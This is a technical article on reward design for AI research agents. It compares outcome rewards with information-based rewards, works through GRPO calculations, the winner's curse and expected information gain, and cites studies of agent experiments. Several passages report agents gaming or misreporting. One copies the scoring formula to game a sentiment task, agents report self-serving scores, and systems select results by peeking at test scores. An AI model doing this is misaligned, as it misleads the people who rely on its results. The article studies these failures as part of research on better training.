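# Rewarding informative experiments rather than favorable results when training AI research agents

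## How research agents are trained and what makes an experiment informative

A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes, runs and interprets experiments. In a machine learning experiment, the agent usually changes part of how a model learns, trains the model, and measures the result on a benchmark. Developers often improve research agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more common. They usually use an outcome reward, which depends only on the measured result. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) defines that result as a gain, which is the candidate's benchmark score minus a reference system's score, with the sign flipped when lower scores are better.

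An outcome reward is easy to compute, but it measures whether an idea worked rather than whether the experiment was good. A sloppy experiment that happens to produce a high number therefore earns much more than a careful one showing that a promising idea fails. This problem motivates rewards based on how informative an experiment is, meaning roughly how much its result should change what a reasonable observer believes or does next.

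### The research cycle

In each cycle of its work, an agent proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, implements the test as code, runs the code, and interprets the output, which shapes the next proposal. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) split these steps among separate components in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One model writes an idea in plain language. An implementer then uses a coding model to turn the idea into changes to an existing codebase. It generates ten versions in parallel and sends back those that do not fit the codebase for up to two revisions. A scheduler finds free processors, and a worker runs the training job and uploads the logs. Only the model that writes the ideas learns from the results.

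Before language models existed, machines were already choosing experiments for what they would reveal. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. An agent trained on an outcome reward is closer to Adam's successor, Eve, which was built for early drug discovery and put more weight on optimization, using each round of results to guide the search for better compounds.

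The choice of experiment matters more as ideas become easier to generate. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that the bottleneck in research is moving to physical experimentation and validation. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41 percent said their backlog had grown and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted to a later stage. Hall also notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy users of AI.

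In machine learning, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* that a server can generate many proposals at once with little extra computing, while every experiment needs its own isolated environment and machine time. Researchers who choose experiments well can achieve more with the same machine time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design experiments for the same fixed coding agent to run, and compared how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

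### A running example: the data filter

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new data filter, a rule that discards some of the training text, improves a small language model. It can choose from three experiments.

- **A** is a controlled comparison. The agent trains several models with the filter and several without it, on equal amounts of data, and varies only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples.
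- **B** is a single-seed run: one model with the filter, one without.
- **C** leaves the filter alone and reruns a change that earlier experiments have already all but shown to help.

C will probably produce the best score but teach the agent almost nothing new. B takes few resources, but its result could easily be due to the random seed. A takes the most resources, but it is the only one of the three with a good chance of settling the question, and it can settle it either way.

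The example has a close counterpart in practice. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, let agents write rules for picking 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the selection. The comparison was a random subset, with the model, training budget, recipe and evaluator all fixed. On AIME25, a mathematics competition set that the agents never saw during the search, the best rule raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries from 33.33 to 46.67 percent. The gain may be large, but it amounts to four more problems in a set of 30. The budget also allowed only one training trial per research plan, so each comparison inside the search was nearer to B than to A.

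### How training changes the agent

Reinforcement learning acts on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action. For each task the training system samples a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt, and gives each a reward. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares every rollout with the others in its group. If the group has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

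$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic form, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the hypothesis, design, code and write-up all become more likely or all less likely.

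If the small model scores 48, 50, 50 and 52 percent after four rollouts on the data-filter task, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 30, 50, 50 and 70 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A two-point difference that may be only seed noise therefore moves the policy as much as a twenty-point one. Yang and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, which keeps the scale. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

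If the first rollout crashes and receives a reward of 0, the rewards are 0, 50, 50 and 52, and the advantages are about −1.73, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.64. The three rollouts that ran have similar advantages, so the update mostly trains the policy to write code that runs.

Something like this seems to have happened to Si and colleagues, whose policy learned mostly to propose safe ideas. In one of their two tasks, pre-training a small language model, the reward was one divided by the validation loss, with 0 for a failed run. The baseline recipe, with a loss of 3.255, earned about 0.307, and the best recipe found by a separate evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.1407, would earn about 0.318. Compared with the baseline, a crash therefore lowered the reward by about 27 times as much as the best recipe raised it. Over 68 rounds of training on groups of 128 ideas, the average reward rose from 0.194 to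 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. Two simple modifications accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Ideas with longer reasoning behind them more often failed to run, and the reasoning got shorter as training went on.

### Negative, inconclusive and failed

An agent that reports no improvement from the filter may be describing any of three situations. A negative result comes from an experiment sensitive enough to have found an improvement, so it counts against the hypothesis. An inconclusive result leaves the hypothesis about as likely as before, often because the experiment was too weak. A failed run provides no evidence, because the code crashed, the time ran out, or the filter was never switched on. A filter that was never switched on is the hardest of these failures to notice, since the run finishes normally and returns a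 believable difference of zero.

The phrase "no significant difference" covers both of the first two cases, and it supports the absence of an effect only if the experiment could have detected one. Suppose that changing only the seed produces normally distributed benchmark scores with a standard deviation of one point, and that the agent is testing for a one-point gain. With $n$ models in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{2/n}$ points. The third column below gives the chance that a conventional test at the 5 percent level would detect a true one-point gain. The last column gives the updated (posterior) probability of a one-point gain after a measured difference of exactly zero, assuming a prior of 50 percent that the filter adds one point and 50 percent that it adds nothing.

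| Models per arm | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a one-point gain | Probability of the gain after measuring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 11% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 35% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 81% | 2% |

The measured difference is the same in every row. With one model per arm, the result is inconclusive, because the agent's credence should fall only from 50 percent to 44. With sixteen, it is a strong negative result. With five per arm, which many people would call a careful experiment, the result falls in between. An outcome reward computed from the measured difference is zero in all three cases.

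An experiment can also miss its target without producing a negative result. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked agents to propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, each with a numerical threshold fixed in advance, and had separate agents carry them out. All but three delivered a result. Among the experiments that missed their threshold but that model auditors judged sound, model reviewers found the evidence informative in half. Four agents tested nearly the same claim, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the agents had set a threshold of 5 percentage points for the difference and met it, while the fourth had set 8 and missed it. Sound experiments did not always produce informative evidence. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38 percent of Luna's sound experiments yielded informative evidence, compared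 with 74 percent of Sol's. Language models made these judgments, so the percentages deserve some caution, but the distinction between a missed target and a negative result does not depend on them.

A disappointing result can also redirect the search. In one of the code-data runs of Ding and colleagues, a plan that focused the selection on code scored 44.87 percent, and a follow-up that shortened the examples fell to 42.82. A later plan took the hint and held length constant while it reduced repetition, an idea that came from earlier findings about redundancy, and it reached 48.06. The question had sharpened from whether long reasoning harms learning to whether repetition does. Scored by its gain over the parent plan, the shortening experiment was a loss. (With one trial per plan, the two-point drop may have been noise, in which case the agent drew a useful lesson from weak evidence.)

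### Three jobs for a score

People can use a score to train the policy, help choose the next experiment, or certify a finding. They often use the same score for all three, though each use has different requirements.

Training uses a score many thousands of times, so computing it has to use few resources. Repeated use averages out some of the score's random error but not its systematic error. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that a language model predicts in place of running the experiment. Their bound on how far the trained policy ends up from the best one has a noise term that shrinks as the training steps get smaller and a bias term that remains however long training lasts.

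Steering means using a score within a single research project to decide what to try next, based on what has worked so far. It need not change the agent's policy, and a rough score is good enough if it ranks the options correctly. Certifying means using a score to support the claim, made to other people, that the filter helps. That score should come from evidence the agent could neither see nor optimize against.

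Ding and colleagues used one score to guide their agents and a held-out score to judge the results, and their findings show why the separation matters. In the later part of their mathematics search, the average score that guided the agents rose from 47.78 to 54.44 percent, while the held-out score fell from its peak of 46.67 to 41.11, still above the random-subset baseline of 33.33. The guiding score alone would have suggested steady progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also separate the two, showing the model under evaluation its validation scores but hiding its test scores. The benchmark in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) does the same. Si and colleagues did not separate them in their other task, on mathematical reasoning. They used accuracy on one validation set as the training reward, as the guide for the evolutionary search, and as the headline result, which was 69.4 percent against a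 baseline of 48.0.

Replacing the outcome reward changes how the agent is trained, but developers can still use a held-out benchmark to decide whether to put the filter it tested into use.

There are four main candidates for a reward that doesn't depend on getting a favorable result. Information gain rewards the agent for reducing uncertainty over a list of possible answers. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model to ask better questions in the game Twenty Questions. Accurate prediction rewards the agent for correctly estimating in advance how likely the filter is to help. Correct diagnosis rewards it for naming the true cause of a result, in tasks where the designers planted that cause and so know what it is. Judged design rewards it according to a model's or person's rating of how well the experiment could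 answer its question, whatever the answer turns out to be.

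## How outcome rewards treat lucky gains and negative results

Careful measurement can keep an outcome reward from being too high for a lucky gain. But a sound negative result still gets no reward, however precisely the agent establishes it.

### How much of the best result is luck

The gain that an agent measures for change $i$ has two parts:

$$y_i = \tau_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The true effect $\tau_i$ is the average gain the change would produce over infinitely many runs. The run noise $\varepsilon_i$ comes from the random seed and other chance variation in a single run.

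Suppose an agent tries eight changes to a training recipe, running each once. The true effects are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.54$ points. The largest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured gain averages about 0.77 points.

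Most of that is luck. Given a measured gain, the expected true effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid y_i] = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.5^2}\,y_i \approx 0.14\,y_i,$$

so a measured gain of 0.77 corresponds on average to a true gain of about 0.11. The other 0.66 points will tend to vanish when someone repeats the run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. (The change that really is the best of the eight is worth about 0.28 points on average, but with this much noise the agent will usually pick a different one.)

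GRPO trains the policy on lucky gains as if they were real. If the eight changes come from eight rollouts in one group, the winner's advantage averages about 1.6. It would average the same if there were no noise and every difference were real, so the size of the update does not indicate how much of the gain was luck.

More runs per change help, at a price:

| Runs per change | Total runs | Best measured gain (points) | Real part (points) |
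|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Suppose an agent has 32 runs. If it tries 32 different changes once each, its best measured gain will average 1.11 points, of which 0.15 will be real. If it instead tests eight changes four times each, it will find a slightly better change, but its best measured gain will be less than half as large. An agent rewarded for its best measured gain will therefore learn to try many changes and never repeat a run.

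Developers can also shrink each measured gain toward its prior mean, here zero. With $n$ runs per change, they multiply the average measured gain by $0.04/(0.04+0.25/n)$, which is 0.14 for one run and 0.72 for sixteen. Under GRPO, shrinking matters only when rollouts in a group use different numbers of runs. A gain of 0.8 from a single run shrinks to 0.11, while a gain of 0.3 from sixteen runs shrinks to 0.22, so the sixteen-run experiment earns the higher reward. The correction depends on an accurate prior, which developers would have to estimate from earlier changes to similar recipes.

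### When the noise averages out

There is a good defense of noisy rewards. Reinforcement learning does not rest on any one rollout. It nudges the policy many times, and luck that favors an idea in one rollout counts against it in another. Write $\nabla\log\pi$ for the direction in which training must move the policy to make a given rollout more likely. In the basic method the average update is the reward times this direction, and

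$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

as long as the noise averages zero whatever the agent does. On average, then, the policy moves exactly as it would if it could see the true effects.

Luck averages out only with enough rollouts. If two ideas' true effects differ by 0.2 points and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the better idea scores higher 61 percent of the time after one rollout of each. Its average is higher 92 percent of the time after 25 rollouts of each, and almost always after 100.

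Research rollouts take a lot of compute, and an agent seldom proposes the same idea a hundred times. In the pre-training experiment of Si and colleagues, each run could take up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or as much as 29,000 GPU-hours for 8,704 rollouts. This many rollouts can teach a policy which familiar kinds of change tend to help, but they provide much less evidence about an unusual idea that appeared once.

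Many training systems update the policy as results arrive, without waiting for the slowest job, so slow experiments supply fewer samples. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, show that an action's total contribution to training is then inversely proportional to its running time. On one text-classification task, their agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods reached 0.65. A controlled comparison with sixteen models per arm, trained one after another, takes sixteen times as long as a single-seed run, so it would supply a sixteenth as many samples. Yang et al. cancel this bias by multiplying each update by the experiment's running time.

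A more serious failure occurs when developers transform the noisy score before using it as a reward. Suppose they count every loss as zero to avoid discouraging bold ideas. A worthless change tested in a single run then earns 0.20 points on average, because unlucky losses no longer offset lucky gains. The same change earns 0.05 if tested sixteen times, while a real improvement of 0.2 points earns 0.20 with the same number of tests. The agent can therefore earn as much from one run of a worthless change as from sixteen runs of a real improvement, and it learns this more reliably with more rollouts.

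Rewarding the best of several runs has a similar effect. The best of four runs is about one standard deviation above the average, so a worthless change is rewarded with 0.5 points when the noise is 0.5 and 1 point when the noise is 1. An agent can raise its reward by making its experiments noisier, for example by evaluating on fewer problems. Si and colleagues used a mild version of this reward in their mathematics task, where an idea's score was the highest validation accuracy reached during training.

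Rewarding agents for passing a threshold also favors variance. MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle machine learning competitions, awards agents bronze, silver and gold medals according to where they would have placed among the human entrants. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0 in one of these competitions, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the paper's own experiments, a basic version of the agent AIDE won gold 11.8 percent of the time, against 5.9 percent for a variant named Fusion, a difference of three submissions. Yet Fusion submitted a valid solution more often (96.1 percent against 78.4) and placed 10.4 percentile points higher on average. Using gold medals as the training reward would have pushed the policy toward behaving like the less reliable agent.

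### Selection luck in working agents

Research agents are also subject to the winner's curse even without training, whenever they generate many candidates and keep the one with the best score. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* by running several search strategies on 22 MLE-bench tasks. The agents guided their search with a validation score computed on held-back parts of the training data, and submitted the candidate that scored highest. If they had instead submitted the candidate with the best test score, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

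Toledo and colleagues also let the test score guide the whole search. For the two more exploratory strategies, this helped no more than using it only for the final choice. Those agents had already found better solutions but submitted the wrong ones. For the greedy strategies, which always build on the best-scoring solution so far, the final choice accounted for more than 60 percent of the gap, so misleading scores had also misdirected some of the search.

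The 9 to 13 points somewhat overstate how much a better selection method could recover, because the candidate with the best test score is partly lucky on the test set, just as the one with the best validation score is partly lucky on the validation set. The figures also come from mid-2025, when the best of these agents won medals on about 47 percent of attempts at the 22 tasks. By November 2026, *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) had won medals on 76 percent of the full set of 75 tasks, and the gap may have changed too.

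Toledo and colleagues described the problem as overfitting. In *AIRA2*, an overlapping team (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) later attributed it to evaluation noise. When agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, performance peaked early and then declined, as before. The team then fixed the splits in advance, hid the validation labels, and had a separate program compute every score. Average placing after 24 hours rose from the 57th percentile to the 72nd. It reached the 76th over the next two days, while agents without the new protocol did not improve. Choosing the final candidate on data the search had never used made little further difference, so the agents had probably not memorized the data used to guide the search.

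The new protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lucky splits from the effects of bugs and self-serving scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw evaluation bugs that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data, and errors like these do not average out to zero. Either way, better measurement recovered most of what the agents had been losing, and the team kept the measured score as the agents' goal throughout.

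An agent can also bias an otherwise clean evaluation by looking at the test results before it decides what to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a project from idea to finished paper. They picked five candidates from each of 20 projects on a synthetic classification task, so that training, validation and test scores all ranked the five in the same order. They then swapped the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score and vice versa. Each system chose among the candidates 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the swapped ones.

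| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 instead picked the worst-trained candidate about half the time. The swapped data are strange, and a careful researcher who saw a well-trained model fail its test would look for a bug before choosing. But neither choice's test score was safe to report, because the systems had used that score to choose.

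Readers of the finished paper would have trouble noticing this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect it. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70 percent of the time. The logs contain the discarded attempts, including the negative results.

### What a negative result earns

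Suppose now that measurement is perfect and the data filter from the running example does nothing. An agent that runs the controlled comparison A measures a gain of zero, one that runs the single-seed comparison B measures zero on average, and one that reruns the well-supported change C earns whatever that change is worth. Even with unlimited rollouts and no bias, an outcome reward for each experiment gives A and B the same average reward and gives C more. If the filter does harm, the agent that runs A earns a negative reward for discovering it.

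Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, one agent picks C and measures a gain of 0.5, two pick B and measure 0.7 and −0.6, and one picks A and measures 0. The advantages are then +0.70 for C, +1.09 and −1.49 for the two runs of B, and −0.30 for A. Training makes the policy less likely to pick A, although A was the only experiment that settled a question. The largest reward goes to a run of B whose result is misleading.

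Defenders of outcome rewards can reply, with good reason, that the episode is too short. A research project consists of many experiments, and its final result is what matters. If the whole project is one rollout and the reward is its final result, a negative result earns credit through its effect on later work. Ding and colleagues' shortening experiment lost two points but led to a better plan, so it would earn a share of the later gain.

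A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose the filter has a 50 percent chance of adding one point and otherwise adds nothing. The agent has time to fully develop either the filter or another change that reliably adds 0.4 points, but not both. Without a test, the agent should choose the filter, which gains 0.5 points on average. If it can first run a quick and decisive test, it keeps the filter when the filter works and switches when it does not, for an average gain of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The test raises the average gain by 0.2 points, all of which comes from projects where the filter fails the test, because those projects end with 0.4 points instead of none. An outcome reward over the full project therefore gives credit for exactly the negative results that change what the agent does next, and no one has to define or measure information.

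This is hard to learn from experience, because the final gain varies from project to project. The filter sometimes works and sometimes does not, and the final measurement has noise of its own. If that noise is again 0.5 points, developers would need about 165 projects with the test and 165 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5 percent level, even if the projects were alike in every other respect. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) reports research attempts by frontier models that averaged 25 experiments and 5.4 hours each. At that length, learning the value of this one kind of decision would take nearly 1,800 hours across the 330 projects.

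The reward is also sparse. A project of 25 experiments produces a single number, and basic GRPO gives the decisive test no more credit than the correction of a typo. Even a good test earns nothing unless the agent acts on the result, so early in training, a policy that runs good experiments but ignores their results isn't rewarded for running them. Developers can train a second model to estimate the final result from the middle of a project and credit each step with the change in that estimate, but this model has to learn from the same scarce results. Another way to avoid the delay is to reward information as soon as an experiment produces it.

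Yang, He-Yueya and Liang tried a simpler kind of intermediate reward. They gave their agent 0.1 points for each stage its program completed, such as loading the data or training the model, and −10 for a program that failed completely. A frozen copy of the original language model inserted the statements that tracked these stages, so that the agent being trained would not award itself points. This partial credit helps a weak agent produce working code, but it would reward A and B equally because both run to the end.

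### Narrowing toward safe changes

If C earns a higher reward than A, training should gradually fill an agent's proposals with changes like C. Si and colleagues found something close to this in their pre-training task, where the two changes that came to dominate were replacing one standard normalization layer with another and averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. In the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, while the best reward in each round again showed no upward trend. Even the improved average was below the unmodified baseline's 0.480, partly because failed runs counted as zero. Si and colleagues argue that discovery depends more on the best idea than on the average one. As remedies, they briefly tried showing the policy earlier results, rewarding length, and penalizing similar ideas. None gave a clear early gain, and they stopped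 the trials.

The same scores were more useful for guiding a search. The evolutionary search reached 69.4 percent on the mathematics task, beating the best solution from a Stanford graduate class, which scored 68.8. The search used much stronger models than the 30-billion-parameter policy that Si and colleagues trained, so this is not a clean comparison between search and training. Still, the result shows that measured outcomes can lead to unusually good solutions when the model proposing ideas can read what happened instead of receiving one number per idea.

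Search can also narrow when the language model proposing experiments is not being trained. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which such a model proposes an edit to a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves by more than a set margin. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50 to 70 percent. A monitor that compared only the changed lines of code would have missed this decline. Raising the model's sampling temperature, the usual remedy for repetitive output, made little difference.

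By round 300, the gains on the score that guided the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on other benchmarks. Some of that gap is expected, because the other benchmarks tested related skills on different material, and a loop that improves grade-school arithmetic need not improve science questions equally. As a control, He and colleagues ran a loop that drew its edits at random from a pool the model had written in the first round. Those random edits kept 74 to 81 percent of their gains on the other benchmarks, while the adaptive loop kept 38 to 49 percent. In the pre-training task, the adaptive loop improved the guiding score about twice as much as random edits did, but multiplying each method's gain by the share that carried over gives practically the same improvement on the other benchmarks. In the other three tasks, the adaptive loop kept a lead on those benchmarks, but a much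 smaller one than on the guiding score.

He and colleagues improved the loop while still using the measured score to guide it. They favored kinds of edit that had become rare and rejected proposals too similar to recent ones. Every ten rounds, they also checked the program against a second set of benchmarks and returned to an earlier version if the scores on the two sets differed too much. On a third set that the loop never used, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 41 to 74 percent. The gain on the guiding score was only 2 percent smaller than before.

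Narrowing to a few kinds of change is sensible when those changes work. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Agents that converged early and explored in a consistent direction did better, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do well where improvements were plentiful and worse where they were rare. In *Beneath the Diff*, by contrast, the damage came with gains that failed to carry over.

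### The case for measured outcomes

An agent cannot earn an outcome reward by writing well, which is a great advantage over ratings. Lu and colleagues built Scientist World on this principle, using software to turn 1,000 research papers into runnable tasks. Each task contains a working version of the paper's method, and an agent's score depends on how far its own method improves on the paper's. Ideas that look impressive may fail when run, so Lu and colleagues trained their agent on measured results rather than ratings by other models.

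The score combines many measurements:

$$\text{score} = 100\sum_c w_c\,\frac{\delta_c}{\sigma_c\,b}.$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the gain over the paper's method on metric $c$, $w_c$ is the metric's weight, and $\sigma_c$ is the spread of results on it among a fixed group of frontier models. The constant $b$ scales the scores so that the absolute values of the group's scores average 100. A score of zero means the agent matched the paper's method overall. A typical task has 32 metrics, half of them hidden from the agent. Using many metrics removes some noise, but metrics computed from the same training run are affected by the same random variation.

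Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas and had one fixed frontier model implement every idea on ten held-out papers. The median score was 41 before training. It rose to 84 after the model learned to imitate 1,000 examples of frontier models' reasoning and ideas, and to 106 after GRPO on 1,500 ideas with known results. Imitation accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, and the outcome reward for the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only ten papers.

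They also accept that luck plays a part, since a strong, well-implemented idea can fail while a simpler one happens to work. Their answer is to average over many tasks. This is the zero-mean defense again, and it is much better suited to a thousand varied tasks than to the single research problem on which Si and colleagues trained each policy. As further support, they report a correlation of 0.89 between a language model's ratings of research quality and the measured scores. The judge did not see the scores, but one of the five qualities it rated was how far the attempt had moved the metric, so part of the agreement was built in.

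Yang, He-Yueya and Liang found large gains from outcome rewards in a much smaller model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks, and it outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model of 2024 running inside AIDE, on eight of them. Its average advantage across the 12 tasks was 22 percent. On a leaf-classification task, training cut the small model's error from 0.884 to 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude. These scores are the best of 128 samples, chosen by the same grader that supplied the training reward, so the winner's curse inflates them somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in leaf classification.

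The plain outcome reward also led one agent to game a task that asked for the phrase carrying a tweet's sentiment. The agent stopped using machine learning, copied the scoring formula into its program, and used the formula to pick a word from each test tweet. An agent cannot easily raise a measured score with persuasive writing, but it can still exploit whatever the measurement leaves out.

Both studies show that agents trained on measured results get better at producing them, but neither tests whether long projects reward useful negative results. Lu and colleagues rewarded one idea at a time, and Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's agent either wrote a solution or improved an earlier one. When an experiment rules something out in such a short episode, there is almost no later work for that finding to change.

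## Measuring what an experiment is expected to teach

In a short episode, a negative result must be rewarded immediately or it won't be rewarded at all. This requires a measure of how much the agent learned from the experiment. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) took Shannon's measure of uncertainty from communication theory and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now call this approach Bayesian experimental design.

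### Expected information gain

The calculation starts from two ingredients. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each hypothesis $\theta$ before the experiment. The likelihood $p(y \mid \theta, x)$ is the probability of each result $y$ if $\theta$ is true and the agent runs design $x$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the result:

$$p(\theta \mid y, x) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

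Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. In bits, it is

$$H[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit. At 95 percent confidence the entropy is 0.29 bits, and at certainty it is zero. The expected information gain (EIG) of a design is the average drop in entropy that its result will bring:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(\theta \mid y, x)].$$

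This quantity is also the mutual information between hypothesis and result, and mutual information is symmetric. The same number therefore comes out if one starts from the result instead:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y \mid \theta, x)].$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the result is. The second measures the noise, which is how unpredictable the result would still be to someone who already knew the truth.

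*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the subtraction with a game of identifying a famous man born in the 20th century. In its made-up figures, the answer to whether he is European carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Only 0.17 bits would remain if the player knew who he was, so the question is expected to yield 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who he was, so that question is expected to yield only 0.01. If the answers contain no noise, the subtracted term is zero. For equally likely hypotheses, the best yes-or-no question is then the one that splits them in half, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* shows (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025).

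### The data filter in bits

Suppose each experiment in the running example returns either a positive or a negative result. The controlled comparison, A, detects a real improvement 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The single-seed run, B, has rates of 60 and 40 percent. Before running A or B, the agent gives even odds that the filter works. C is as reliable as A, but the agent is already 95 percent sure that the change C retests works.

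| Experiment | Prior | Chance of a positive result | Uncertainty in the result (bits) | Part due to noise (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| C | 95% | 86% | 0.584 | 0.469 | 0.115 |

A reward for positive results would still rank C first, but EIG ranks A first by a wide margin. EIG also ranks C above B, because C's reliable retest of a nearly settled question is expected to teach more than B's unreliable test of an open one.

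A negative result from A is as informative as a positive one. A positive result raises the agent's confidence in a real gain from 50 percent to 90, a negative result lowers it to 10, and both remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty. This equality depends on the error rates. A weaker test might detect a real gain only 35 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. A positive result would then raise the agent's confidence to 88 percent and remove 0.46 bits, while a negative result would lower it only to 41 percent and remove 0.03. A reward based on information is therefore large for a failure to find an effect only if the experiment had a good chance of finding one. This means negative and inconclusive results get different rewards without a separate rule to distinguish them.

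### Scoring a result that has come in

EIG belongs to a design before anyone runs it. Developers can also compute a realized information gain from the actual result, and there are three common ways to do it. One is the entropy reduction, $H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y)]$. Another is the divergence of the posterior from the prior,

$$D = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y)\log_2\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}.$$

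The last is the rise in the log probability of the true answer $\theta^*$, or $\log_2\,[p(\theta^* \mid y)/p(\theta^*)]$, which requires knowing the true answer. For experiment C, they come out as follows, in bits:

| Result of C | Does the change really work? | Chance | Entropy reduction | Divergence | Rise in log probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 85.5% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
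| Positive | No | 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.05 | −3.10 |
| Negative | Yes | 9.5% | −0.62 | 0.53 | −0.49 |
| Negative | No | 4.5% | −0.62 | 0.53 | 2.68 |
| Average | | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

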